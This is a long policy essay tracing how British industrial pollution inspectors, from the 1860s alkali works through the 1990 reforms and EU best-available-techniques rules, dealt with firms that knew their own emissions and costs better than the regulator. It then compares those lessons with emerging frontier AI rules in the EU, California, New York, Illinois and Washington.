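An alkali inspector needed to know how much gas or dust a works released, and how much cleaner it could be and at what cost. The owner was better placed to know both. Emissions changed from hour to hour, and the inspector could see them only when he visited. Better instruments and more staff could narrow that gap. Costs were harder to discover, because an owner who expected disclosure to lead to a stricter standard had good reason not to discuss them.

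### Watching the flue

Smith and his four sub-inspectors at first had 64 works to watch, and an owner could release gas as soon as they had left. So that sampling could continue after they left, Fletcher designed a sealed sampler that stayed in the flue for days at a time, which the Environmental Chemistry Group calls a compound self-acting aspirator. He also designed an anemometer to measure how fast gas moved through a flue, according to Grace's Guide, an online history of British industry.

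The two instruments worked best together. A sample shows how much acid each cubic foot of gas contains, but the weight of acid leaving a works also depends on the volume of gas. A flue that carries 10,000 cubic feet a minute at the legal limit of one-fifth of a grain per cubic foot releases about 190 kilograms of acid a day. An owner could halve the concentration by mixing the gas with an equal volume of fresh air, but an inspector who measured the flow could detect the dilution.

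Heat could also mislead an inspector, because gas expands as it warms, so a cubic foot from a hot flue holds less acid than a cubic foot of the same gas when cool. The 1906 Act therefore required inspectors to correct their readings to 60°F and a standard pressure. Without that correction, the acid reading from a flue at 150°C would have been about a third too low.

A sampler that blends several days' gas can still miss a short release. If a works ran at a tenth of the legal limit for three days, apart from one hour at forty times the limit, its average would be about two-thirds of the limit and it would pass. The aspirator also sampled only the flue it stood in, and Hawes writes that owners were tempted to send acid gas up a furnace chimney instead.

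The inspectors may have trusted the firms too much. Garwood finds evidence that they underestimated fraud by managers and workmen, and cites Joseph Davis's description of deceptive tactics at Steeles chemical works in 1875. Smith had good reason to expect honest mistakes, since so many owners in 1864 had no idea what they were releasing, but that expectation would make an inspector slower to notice fraud.

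The law gave inspectors wide powers of entry and made owners provide facilities for their tests, but the penalty for obstruction was weak. Under the 1906 Act, an owner who kept an inspector out risked a fine of £10, while one caught exceeding a fixed limit risked £50. An owner who knew his gas was over the limit would therefore have saved money by refusing entry. He would probably have faced more inspections later, because the inspectors concentrated on troublesome works. Fletcher wrote in his report for 1886 that when things went wrong, visits were "repeated at short intervals until the desired amendment is reached".

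Owners could not always see what their own workmen were doing either. The Act let them make special rules, subject to official approval, for workmen who handled the gas, and fine anyone who broke them up to £2.

### The resident inspector

The council of St Helens wanted an inspector to live in the town. Someone first suggested this in 1874, but Fletcher, who lived twelve miles away in Liverpool, told the Royal Commission on Noxious Vapours that the railway made it unnecessary, though the railway was less useful at night. Foul fogs began in November 1880, and a local doctor complained to the Health Committee after seeing a man retching in the street and finding children and old people struggling to breathe.

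The Alkali Act of 1881 created four new inspectors, and the council asked for one of them. The Local Government Board refused unless the council paid half his salary, as the council at Widnes had agreed to. Councillors then travelled to London and argued, Hawes writes, that works were still releasing many gases "in the dead of night" when Fletcher was away. The Board gave way and posted an inspector, Ballard, to the town, at first for three months.

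Smith thought that a town that wanted an inspector to catch offenders should pay half the cost. His objection to the posting itself was partly reasonable. An inspector who lies in wait learns more about what a works releases, but its managers will probably tell him less about how it runs and what improvements would cost. Smith learned much of what he knew about technique from talking to managers.

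Ballard's record suggests that the two jobs conflicted less than Smith feared. From July 1883 the council's nuisance inspectors reported anything suspicious straight to him, and he supervised how the makers laid their waste heaps, which required the makers' cooperation. He had the advantage of dealing with a few works in one town. When the Board moved him to Chester, it argued that the arrangement had always been temporary and that the declining alkali trade needed less watching.

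The 1906 Act kept a version of the Widnes bargain. A local authority could apply for an additional inspector living near the works if it paid at least half his salary. A poor town with bad air therefore had less chance of getting one than a rich town.

### Visits and tests in the 1970s

By the 1970s each inspector had far more works to cover. The table's figures for 1865 come from Smith's first report, and those for later years are official figures from Hansard.

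| Year | Inspectors in post | Works | Works per inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1865 | 5 | 64 | 13 |
| 1970 | 26 | 1,621 | 62 |
| 1971 | 36 | 1,875 | 52 |
| 1972 | 35 | 2,170 | 62 |
| May 1974 | 37 | 2,158 | 58 |

The government recruited quickly in 1971, but ministers were also adding processes to the register, so by the end of 1972 each inspector had as many works to cover as before. According to Hansard (1974), two of the 42 staff in December 1974 worked from Swindon and covered all or part of ten counties.

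Inspectors made about 14,000 visits in 1973, nearly two per inspector every working day and about six for each registered works. Like Fletcher, they went more often where there was trouble. They visited J. D. Campbell and Sons in Warrington 6 times in 1973, 14 times in 1974 and 19 times in 1975 (Hansard, 1976), and called on the local authority 23 times in 1975 about incidents connected with the works.

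Most visits produced no measurement. A works could expect about one quantitative test a year, or two if the inspectors' gas analyses and samples were separate tests. If a works broke its limit one hour in every ten, an inspector who took one reading a year at a random time would have a 10% chance of catching it that year. Six such readings, one at every visit, would raise the chance to 47%. Visits without a test still had some value, because an experienced inspector could spot a broken fan or an idle washer, but he could not measure the works' emissions that way.

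The Inspectorate was weakest on dust. It had been responsible for most of the country's heavy dust emitters since 1958, but in May 1972 its testing teams were still only planned (Hansard (1972)). A year later Eldon Griffiths told the Commons that there were four teams, mainly for grit and dust, and that the Inspectorate was adequately equipped (Hansard (1973)). By the end of 1974 the teams had only five members in total.

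Firms therefore measured most emissions themselves. By 1978, according to Hansard (1978), they had to keep records and report incidents. The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution thought industry should do the regular monitoring, and there is a sensible case for that, since the firm is on site every day. But self-measurement works only if the inspector's own checks can expose a false figure. One reading a year could rarely do so, because a manager could blame a high result on a bad day. The public, who might have noticed something wrong, did not see the figures.

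### Advising the owners

The early inspectors knew more than most owners about what a plant could achieve. Few owners employed a chemist, most had no scientific training, and their workers followed each process like a recipe. Inspectors who came to test the gas ended up explaining how to run the tower. Smith was patient with the owners. In the first report, which Derby quoted in Hansard, he defended some delays by saying it was good to convince each manufacturer that the figures for his own works were accurate.

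Inspectors also knew many works, while an owner usually knew only his own. *An Evaluation of Ferdinand Hurter's Contribution* (Townsend, 1998), a thesis on a leading alkali chemist, describes a trade of family firms and small partnerships that barely cooperated commercially before 1890. Derby told the Lords of ten works within a square mile that had together released 255 tons of acid gas a week. After a year of inspection, seven were releasing none, two very little, and one had closed. When neighbouring works had achieved this, an owner could hardly tell an inspector that good condensation was impossible.

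An inspector who carried one firm's methods to another could give the second firm a commercial advantage, so inspectors had to confine their advice to what a works needed to meet the limit. The 1906 Act disqualified anyone with an interest in a registered works or in a patent for controlling its gases, and anyone employed by a chemical works. This stopped inspectors from prescribing their own inventions, but it also meant that a works chemist had to leave industry before becoming an inspector, which must have narrowed the choice of recruits. In his report for 1881, quoted by Garwood, Smith complained that the public took inspectors for policemen when they had been "more as teachers raising up the standard of labour in the works".

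The firms caught up with the inspectors as they hired their own chemists. Alkali makers commonly employed resident chemists from the 1870s. One of the ablest was Ferdinand Hurter, a Swiss with a doctorate from Heidelberg who joined Gaskell Deacon & Co. of Widnes in 1867. Hurter studied how liquids absorb gases, the principle on which Gossage's tower depended, and paid close attention to what each process cost. Townsend says that early Leblanc makers had given costs little priority because they faced little competition. So in 1864 an owner may not have known much more than the inspector about what an improvement would cost. Twenty years later, a firm with a chemist like Hurter could work out the cost and did not have to share it.

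The United Alkali Company, formed by the 1890 merger, made Hurter its chief chemist. He set up a central laboratory, one of the first research departments in British chemical manufacturing. Fletcher now faced one large company with its own scientists, and most of the separate firms whose results he could have compared had merged into it.

Later inspectors still knew industrial processes intimately by international standards, as Williams notes, but they depended a good deal on firms for information about costs. In 1973 the Chief Inspector compared BPM to "a good system of contract bridge played with a co-operative partner". Bridge partners use their bids to tell each other what cards they hold, but they also win or lose together, which inspectors and firms did not.

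### The ratchet effect

Economists met this problem in centrally planned economies, where a factory that beat its target often got a higher one the next year. Weitzman (1979), in *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives*, modelled a manager weighing the reward for doing well now against the harder targets that would follow. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, assumed that the planner does not know what the factory can do, learns it from the results, and cannot commit in advance to a rule for revising the targets. Under these assumptions, factories show the ratchet effect, producing less than they could to avoid harder targets later.

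A BPM inspector was in much the same position as the planner. He could not credibly promise to ignore a better technique, because his job was to notice such techniques and require them elsewhere.

Suppose a firm spends 1 a year on pollution control and discovers that it could meet a much stricter standard for 4. If it shows the inspector how, it gets a one-time benefit of 2, perhaps through quick approval of a new plant. The inspector then makes the stricter standard compulsory, and the firm pays an extra 3 a year from then on. At an interest rate of 10%, that is equivalent to paying 30 today. Showing the technique therefore leaves the firm 28 worse off, so it will keep quiet even if its neighbours would value the cleaner air at far more than 3 a year.

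The calculation changes if rivals would find the new standard more expensive. They might have to raise prices or give up customers, and some of that business would come to the firm that spoke up. Call this advantage *A* a year. Revealing the technique pays if

2 + (*A* − 3)/0.1 > 0

which means that *A* must be more than 2.8. The one-off reward makes little difference, and the firm needs its rivals' difficulties to cover nearly all of its extra cost.

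The Inspectorate's leniency towards old plant made neighbours wait longer for cleaner air, but it also gave firms slightly less reason to hide cleaner methods. If every existing works could keep to the old standard for ten years, the extra cost and the advantage over rivals would both start ten years later, while the reward of 2 would still come at once. The firm would then need an advantage of only about 2.5 a year.

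On this reasoning, a firm will reveal a technique that pays for itself, or one that hurts its rivals more than itself. Equipment makers and patent owners will talk freely, because a stricter standard brings them sales. The worry is that firms will keep quiet about a technique that costs everyone in the trade about the same and earns nothing.

Competition may reduce the ratchet effect in some settings. In labour-market experiments, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011, *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*) found substantial ratchet effects without competition and almost none with it. However, a British works could not look for another Alkali Inspectorate the way a worker whose employer raises the target can look for another employer. Competition between firms would have weakened the effect only where their costs differed.

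### Alkali and cement

The alkali makers did not hide how well they could control acid gas. By early 1865, twenty-six works were condensing all of it, and Smith reported that owners who reached 95% generally wanted to go further. Many could use the acid, so this is the case in which condensing paid for itself. In 1863, some manufacturers who had already bought condensers wanted a law to bind the rest, as the theory also predicts.

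The fixed legal limit may also have helped, although Fletcher thought such limits discouraged improvement. Inspectors could not ask for more than the limit, so a works could do better without prompting a stricter demand. The low average of 1888 is consistent with this, but the price of bleaching powder could explain it equally well.

Sulphur recovery is a closer test, because it was expensive and the inspectors could require it under best practicable means (BPM). The inventors were open about their methods. Mactear patented his, and Chance published his in 1888. The St Helens firms that would have had to pay were much less forthcoming with Smith. By 1890 two of them were using Chance's process, and that year Fletcher proposed making treatment compulsory for everyone, the sequence that firms fear according to the theory. But the process was difficult and the trade was in trouble, so the firms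 had ordinary reasons to hold back.

Anyone could read about precipitators, and suppliers were eager to sell them, but cement makers could keep to themselves what their own kilns were emitting and how cheaply they could improve. They readily installed chains, which raised output, but the first British precipitator came only after injunctions. The Humber works never measured the moisture leaving its chains, so it did not have that information itself. In 1971 Griffiths answered a question about the results of "voluntary co-operation" by citing the fall in cement dust (Hansard), but the big improvement came after the protests of 1962.

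All of this fits both the ratchet effect and the simpler explanation that firms disliked spending £100,000 on something that earned nothing. To distinguish the two, we would need an example of an owner who concealed a cheap method for fear of a stricter limit. There is no clear example in either trade, though successful concealment would leave little evidence.

The cement inspectors' best tactic was to ask for precipitators on old kilns when a firm wanted to build a new kiln. This worked on either explanation. In the example, a firm will give up 30 to satisfy the inspector if the new plant is worth 40 to it, whatever happens to its rivals, and the inspector needs only a rough idea of the firm's costs. Cement makers seldom built kilns, so inspectors rarely had this chance. Frontier labs release new models several times a year, so an inspector with a say over releases could presumably make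 such bargains much more often.

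## Did the reforms of 1987 and 1990 fix the weaknesses?

In 1976 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution criticised the Inspectorate's secrecy but wanted to keep BPM. It proposed extending the duty to waste going into water and onto land, adding guideline figures for the quality of the air people breathed, and giving one inspectorate charge of the most polluting plants. A single inspectorate made sense because keeping waste out of the air could mean putting it somewhere else, as when St Helens makers poured their acid into a brook. To address this, the Commission proposed the "best practicable environmental option" (BPEO), meaning that a works should send its waste wherever it would do the least damage overall (Hersh, 1996, *A Review of Integrated Pollution Control Efforts in Selected Countries*).

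Governments rejected the idea at first and took fourteen years to carry it out, according to Adrian Smith's *Policy Networks and Advocacy Coalitions* (2000). Hersh writes that by 1987 a new environment minister wanted the air inspectors back from the Health and Safety Executive, and an election was coming in which green votes might matter. Hersh adds that industry had dropped its opposition, because it now expected a single inspectorate to treat firms evenly and shield them from European rules that some of them thought irrational. The alkali makers had backed the 1863 Act for similar reasons.

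The reforms help test whether the old regime's faults came from the duty itself or from the Inspectorate's circumstances. Faults that disappeared when Parliament changed the penalties, the staffing or the secrecy rules had come from those circumstances, and those that remained more likely came from the duty.

### A new inspectorate with the old powers

Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Pollution (HMIP) opened in April 1987, before Parliament had given it any new law to enforce. When ministers drafted their consultation paper, *Integrated Pollution Control*, HMIP was still regulating air emissions from some 2,000 industrial sites under the old rules, according to a note sent to the prime minister with the draft. Owens (1989) pointed out in *Integrated Pollution-Control in the United Kingdom* that nobody had yet demonstrated the advantages supporters claimed for the new approach.

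HMIP also had too few people. The table gives the figures that ministers reported to Parliament in 1991, preserved in Hansard.

| Year | People employed | Approved posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 133 | 199 |
| 1988 | 158 | 183 |
| 1989 | 165 | 194 |
| 1990 | 172 | 212 |
| 1991 | 223 | 248 |

A third of HMIP's posts were empty at the start, and almost a fifth were still empty in 1990. In March 1991, weeks before the new system began, HMIP was short of 14 pollution inspectors (Hansard). The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, published its review of HMIP, *Control and Monitoring of Pollution* (1991), that July. By then, ministers had accepted that HMIP might need up to 400 staff, nearly twice as many as it had (Hansard).

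The government did fund more inspectors. HMIP employed 169 by March 1993, whereas the old air inspectorate had brought only 42 into the merger, according to Hansard. Operators eventually applied for permits for about 2,090 industrial processes, or roughly 12 per inspector, about a fifth of an alkali inspector's load in 1974. HMIP's inspectors had more work than this comparison suggests, because they also handled radioactive waste and had to judge discharges to water and land. Even so, the thin staffing of the 1970s was clearly due to budgets, not BPM.

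### What the 1990 Act changed

The Environmental Protection Act 1990 created Integrated Pollution Control (IPC), which HMIP ran for the larger and dirtier processes. Local councils controlled air emissions from about 13,000 smaller ones. Under IPC an operator needed a single authorisation for everything it released to air, water and land. The operator also had to use the "best available techniques not entailing excessive cost" (BATNEEC), a phrase that European law had introduced in 1984 for industrial air pollution.

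Government guidance, reproduced in Gouldson's *Environmental Regulation* (2002), defined the words more fully than anyone had defined "practicable". "Techniques" covered a plant's design, staffing and maintenance as well as its equipment. "Available" meant that the operator could obtain the technique, even from a single foreign supplier, and that it had been shown to work on an industrial scale. It did not have to be in general use. Under that definition, an inspector could probably have called the cement precipitator available soon after the Californian works installed one in 1911, without waiting for a British firm to do the same.

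The Act also moved the burden of explanation from the inspector to the operator. An alkali inspector who went to court had to name the means that the owner had failed to use. Under IPC the operator had to describe its process, estimate its emissions, compare the alternatives and justify its choice before it could lawfully run the plant. The inspector then wrote emission limits into the authorisation, and these were legally binding, unlike the old presumptive limits. HMIP could order improvements or shut down a dangerous process. A magistrates' court could fine an operator up to £20,000, and the Crown Court could impose an unlimited fine.

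The reforms removed most of old plant's protection. New processes had to meet BATNEEC at once, and existing ones usually had four to eight years to meet it or close. Inspectors had to review each authorisation after four years, which Hersh describes as a way of slowly tightening the standards. Ministers brought industries into the system in stages over five years from April 1991. In March 1993 Lord Vinson asked in the Lords whether this was making pollution worse, because firms might keep running unregulated old plant to avoid a demanding standard on new plant (Hansard). Any rule that applies to new plant first creates that temptation, as BPM had for decades, but IPC at least set a deadline for old plant to comply.

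The Act addressed secrecy more directly than any other weakness. One of Hersh's sources recalled that a site inspection under the earlier system often meant an inspector "popping in for a cup of tea". The Act required HMIP to keep public registers of applications, authorisations, enforcement notices, convictions and emission sampling results. The government wanted outsiders to be able to trace a decision back to its evidence.

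The registers had gaps. Firms could ask HMIP to withhold commercially confidential information, and reports on an old plant's progress towards the new standard did not have to be included. In 1994 the environmental publisher ENDS reviewed the first 328 authorisations and found that officials often maintained the registers poorly. People living near a works could now find out what it released, which residents of the cement towns had never been able to do, but they often could not find out why the inspector had accepted it. One inspector told Gouldson that going public was a "key feature that pushed firms along", although outsiders hardly ever looked into an inspector's daily dealings with a firm.

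### The attempt to keep firms at arm's length

With its new powers, HMIP tried to end the old practice of working out requirements together with each firm. Under the new arm's-length approach, firms wrote their own applications and inspectors judged them.

The first applications were poor. ENDS found that fewer than a third compared different ways of controlling pollution, and only a quarter discussed the BPEO even briefly. Many firms rejected cleaner techniques as too expensive, but few gave any costs. HMIP was partly at fault, because its written guidance divided chemical plants into "processes" that did not match the way firms ran them.

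Gouldson's interviews, most of them from 1995 and 1996, include seven HMIP inspectors in Yorkshire and the Humber. One said that industry was getting into "an awful mess" with its applications, and HMIP decided to help. Another said that at arm's length "we weren't getting the dialogue that we need". Inspectors had to learn from a plant's managers how it worked before they could say what it should do. HMIP also had a political reason to help, since widespread failure to comply would have discredited the new system. It could not realistically prosecute instead, because a critical inspector could find something wrong on most sites and HMIP lacked the staff to take them all to court.

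So the inspectors went back to advice and persuasion, keeping what one of them called the "big stick" in reserve. In 1996 ministers merged HMIP into the Environment Agency with the larger National Rivers Authority, whose officers knew rivers better than factories and relied more on sanctions. The two styles clashed, and outsiders again complained of cosiness with industry, but the HMIP inspectors kept their approach.

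Gouldson relies on what inspectors and managers said, and both had reasons to praise a friendly system. Adrian Smith is more critical in his 1997 book *Integrated Pollution Control*. He found that individual inspectors negotiated conditions with individual operators, although the new system had seemed at first to promise more formal regulation. His chapter on carrying out the policy is called "Driving Down Standards", and the next is called "Re-Creating A Policy Community". By "policy community" he means the closed circle of officials and firms that had run air pollution policy before. Gouldson cites Smith and Andrew Jordan, who wrote about IPC in 1993, among those who saw more continuity than change.

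Smith and Gouldson disagree more about whether the negotiation did harm than about why it returned. Both attribute its return to mutual dependence, since the regulator needed the firms' information and cooperation, and the firms needed its approval and flexibility. Gouldson adds that such habits sustain themselves, which makes them hard for a minister to change. HMIP's management did not discourage negotiation. In 1993 a minister described HMIP as becoming a "customer-aware" organisation that would give a better service to industry and the public (Hansard).

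The return to negotiation is the best evidence that negotiation came from the duty itself. HMIP had larger fines, more inspectors, public registers and a legal burden on the operator, yet within a few years its officers were negotiating with firms much as Robert Angus Smith had done. When a duty depends on what each plant can reasonably achieve, somebody has to find that out plant by plant, and the firm usually has the best information.

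The inspectors knew more than their predecessors in two respects. They could search a national database for similar plants and ask a manager why a competitor did better. Where a plant logged its alarms by computer, they could also pick an incident and follow the record of what the staff had done. But confidentiality still kept inspectors from spreading good methods. One knew a cleaner way of making a product but could not tell the firm's competitors, even though doing so would have reduced their emissions. Another admitted, "If you were industry and you wanted to hide something you probably could."

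### Arguing about excessive cost

In July 1990 an MP asked whether HMIP's guidance for each industry would explain what counted as excessive cost. The minister answered that it would "not address what constitutes excessive cost", and pointed to a separate draft on the general meaning of BATNEEC (Hansard). Under that general guidance, inspectors were to compare the cost with the environmental benefit and with the state of the industry, but it gave no threshold.

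A joke about the new test turned BATNEEC into CATNAP, "cheapest available techniques narrowly avoiding prosecution". Tony Hoyle, a manager at the instrument maker ABB, used the phrase in the trade publication edie for operators who cut corners. It fairly described the early applications that ruled out a technique as too expensive without stating its cost. It is less fair to the system as a whole, because an IPC inspector could refuse an authorisation or order an upgrade without prosecuting.

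HMIP tried to make the judgement more explicit with a single score, the integrated environmental index. For each pollutant, the operator divided the amount that its process added to the local environment (*C*) by the level officially considered acceptable there (*S*). It then added up the ratios for air, water and land:

index = sum of (*C* ÷ *S*)

Suppose a firm could spend £1 million a year and score 0.80, £2 million and score 0.30, or £4 million and score 0.25. The second million cuts the index by 0.50, while the next two million cut it by only 0.05. The inspector could reasonably ask for the £2 million option and call the £4 million one excessive. Unlike BPM, the method opened this trade-off to public argument, but it did not settle it. Many pollutants had no legal limit, so officials had to choose a value of *S* for them, and adding the ratios assumes that half the acceptable dose of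 one poison is as bad as half the acceptable dose of another.

The early results were modest. Of about 120 operators who answered the ENDS survey, 8% said IPC had driven them to cut waste and save money, and 9% expected their authorisation to improve their environmental impact significantly. The same survey suggested that IPC had doubled investment in pollution control at the plants it covered by 1993, at an average cost of about £360,000 per existing process. The firms had a motive to play down the benefits and complain about the expense, and Hersh thinks the cost figures are questionable. The survey also came before most plants had entered the system. The inspectors in Gouldson's study thought nearly all their firms had improved, mostly by managing existing equipment better, but they expected those cheap gains to run out.

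### The European cycle

European law took over the duty in 1996, when a directive extended "best available techniques" (BAT) to air, water and land together. Britain moved its plants to the new system between 1999 and 2007, and the Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 gave the system its present form. It differs from BPM mainly in that a single negotiation covers a whole industry across Europe, whereas under BPM each inspector found out what each plant could do.

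The cycle starts when the European Commission's bureau in Seville convenes a working group of national regulators, firms and environmental groups for one industry. Plants submit data on their techniques, emissions and costs, and the group debates which techniques are the best that an operator could reasonably obtain. As under BATNEEC, a technique counts as available even if nobody uses it in the country concerned. The bureau publishes the results in a long reference document.

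The binding part is a short extract called the BAT conclusions. Member states vote on it, and the Commission publishes it as a legal decision. The conclusions give the range of emissions that a plant using BAT can achieve for the main pollutants. The local regulator must set limits that keep each plant within the range, but it cannot dictate the equipment. It may allow a weaker limit only if local conditions or the plant's technical characteristics would make the cost disproportionate to the benefit, and it must publish its reasons. Within four years of publication of the conclusions, the regulator must update existing plants' permits, and the plants must comply.

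This arrangement removes several of the faults that critics had found in the Inspectorate. Environmental groups take part in the talks, whereas no member of the public did when the inspectors settled a presumptive limit. Anyone can read the evidence, and old plants face a deadline. The process is still slow, however. The Commission aims to revise each document about every eight years. It published the first one for food, drink and milk factories in August 2006 and a first draft of the replacement, more than 1,000 pages long, in January 2017. The binding conclusions followed in December 2019, and existing factories had until December 2023 to comply. The thirteen years between editions were no better than the pace Social Audit had complained of in 1974. The deadline still makes a large difference, because a factory on this timetable works to a standard about 17 years old at worst, while a British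 works under BPM could have been 30 years behind.

Firms still supply most of the data, so the ratchet effect persists, and a company may do better to report an average plant than its cleanest one. Environmental groups and national regulators can provide their own figures, which makes selective reporting easier to spot.

The European Commission credits the directive and its predecessors with helping to cut several air pollutants from large industrial plants by as much as three-quarters over about fifteen years. Power stations were also switching from coal to gas and some heavy industry was closing over the same period, so this is an upper bound on what BAT achieved. The Commission also found that most regulators had set their limits at the lenient end of the permitted range. Weak capture is especially likely here, because a plant can comply fully with a published European standard while its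 local regulator asks for the least that the standard allows.

The European Union revised the directive in 2024 to deal with this. Regulators must now set the strictest limit within the range that the particular plant can achieve, and must review any exemption at least every four years. For the most serious breaches, the maximum fine on a company must be at least 3% of its turnover in the Union, and people whose health suffers from an illegal emission can claim compensation. Member states had until 1 July 2026 to put the changes into national law, so there are no results yet. To set the strictest achievable limit, the inspector must also once again assess the individual plant, which the firm knows better than he does.

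Britain left this cycle when its transition out of the European Union ended in December 2020. It kept the BAT conclusions already in force and set up its own procedure for writing new ones, and the 2024 revision does not bind regulators in Great Britain. Britain still applies the principle, but with less evidence. A European working group can compare dozens of similar plants in different countries under different owners, whereas some British industries have only a handful of plants, whose owners may all prefer the same modest standard, much as Fletcher found after the Leblanc firms merged in 1890. British officials can still read the European documents, which reduces the problem if they are willing to follow them. A national inspectorate for frontier labs would probably face the same shortage of comparisons, since most countries have few such labs or none.

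## Which AI rules already rest on evolving best practice?

The European Union requires factories and power stations to use best available techniques, and its AI Act of 2024 applies a similar idea to AI. The Act refers developers of the most capable models to "the state of the art", a standard that rises as techniques improve. Several American states have also passed laws on frontier labs, but these mostly hold each lab to standards it writes itself. Britain, where BPM began, has no such law.

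### Europe's AI Act and its Code

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for model developers apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", models so capable that their failure or misuse could do harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change that number as technology develops. By contrast, only Parliament could change Britain's limit on acid gas, and it never did.

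Article 55 requires a developer to evaluate such a model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Like the BPM clause, the article sets an aim and leaves the method open.

The method is in a Code of Practice that the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025. Independent experts led the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter over nine months, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's website about the Act. A lab that signs commits to a state-of-the-art safety framework. It must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. For each, it decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests the model, adds safeguards and reports the results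 to the Commission.

One of the chapter's principles is that signatories will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method conclusively rules out the risk. The chapter's glossary defines best practice as the methods that developers of such models accept as the best at the time, and the state of the art goes beyond that. As written, this is stricter than BPM. An alkali owner could turn down a better technique because it cost too much, while a signatory using a less advanced method under this principle has to show that the risk is absent. But the chapter also expects measures in proportion to the risk, and cost will probably affect decisions about what is proportionate.

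The Code works much like a presumptive limit. Signing is voluntary, and a lab that follows the Code can use it to show compliance with Article 55. A lab that doesn't follow it must show the Commission another adequate way to comply. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code. The Act requires the Commission's AI Office to encourage revisions, so the Union can tighten the standard without a new Act. European standards bodies may later write formal technical standards, and a lab that meets them will be legally presumed to comply.

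Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model's source code. It can order a lab to reduce a risk, or to restrict a model or take it off the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access carries the same maximum as breaking a duty, whereas the owner of an alkali works paid less for shutting inspectors out than for exceeding a fixed limit.

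The Commission has much less power over an unreleased model than the inspectors had over a new works. A signatory sends in its report by the time the model goes on the market but does not have to wait for approval. The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. A lab that keeps its strongest model for internal use may therefore escape much of the Act, although thieves could steal that model, or its developers could lose control of it, as easily as a released one.

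### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is weaker than a bill the legislature passed in 2024. That bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice, which SB 53 puts into law. The California Assembly's analysts described SB 53 as "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

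California's *SB 53* covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they take account of official standards and "industry-consensus best practices", how they test for catastrophic risk, and how they judge whether their safeguards are adequate. They must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with their reasons, within 30 days. They must also publish a report with each new model, and they normally have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident.

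The law does not require the framework to be good. A company that accurately described weak testing, and then carried it out, would comply. A company risks a penalty of up to $1 million, according to BillTrack50, if it fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement, doesn't report an incident or breaks its own framework. An alkali law on this model would have let each soda maker announce its own target for the share of its gas it would condense, and fined only those that missed their target.

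Under SB 53, a lab can still no longer drop a safeguard quietly, and its framework shows rivals and officials what one company thinks it can manage. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the design as a way to gather evidence. It argues that because AI changes so fast, an early rule may entrench a bad policy, while waiting may leave the public exposed. The law therefore leaves companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and government is expected to verify their claims.

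California's officials can verify little so far. They receive documents and incident reports, but SB 53 gives them no power to test a model or enter a lab. Ziosi and colleagues want the state to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. The law's definitions, including the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, can also become outdated as developers learn to do more with less computation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

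New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, had a similar history. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after the legislature agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports her complaint that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, removed the ban. The law now requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

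Both states therefore considered setting a standard for labs' safeguards, which would have been the nearest American equivalent to BPM, but ended up requiring labs to disclose their safeguards instead.

New York's RAISE Act creates something that California lacks, an office for frontier AI in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, confirms that this office can write rules. If it wrote rules on what an adequate framework contains, and revised them as the leading labs improved, New York would have something close to an elastic band. But the office might equally confine its rules to forms and deadlines. A lab could also argue in court that the office cannot use a rule to restore a requirement that the legislature removed from the bill.

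The amendments also seem to have cut the penalties. According to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site, the original text allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the governor's office announced $1 million and $3 million instead. For a lab with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $3 million penalty is 0.015% of revenue, while the maximum European fine would be $600 million.

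Illinois has gone further in checking labs' compliance. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large AI companies to have a risk framework and a yearly independent audit, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). An auditor can find out whether a lab follows its framework. Whether the audits lead to stricter safety standards will depend on whether auditors may also judge if the framework is adequate.

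### Washington and London

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI safety, and none that overrides the state laws. The attempts to override them have come mainly from the executive, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes them. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has argued each time that the administration has no power to cancel state law.

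The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. As introduced, it would bar states from putting "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, the subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. An earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and one safety group said that draft did too little about dangerous systems.

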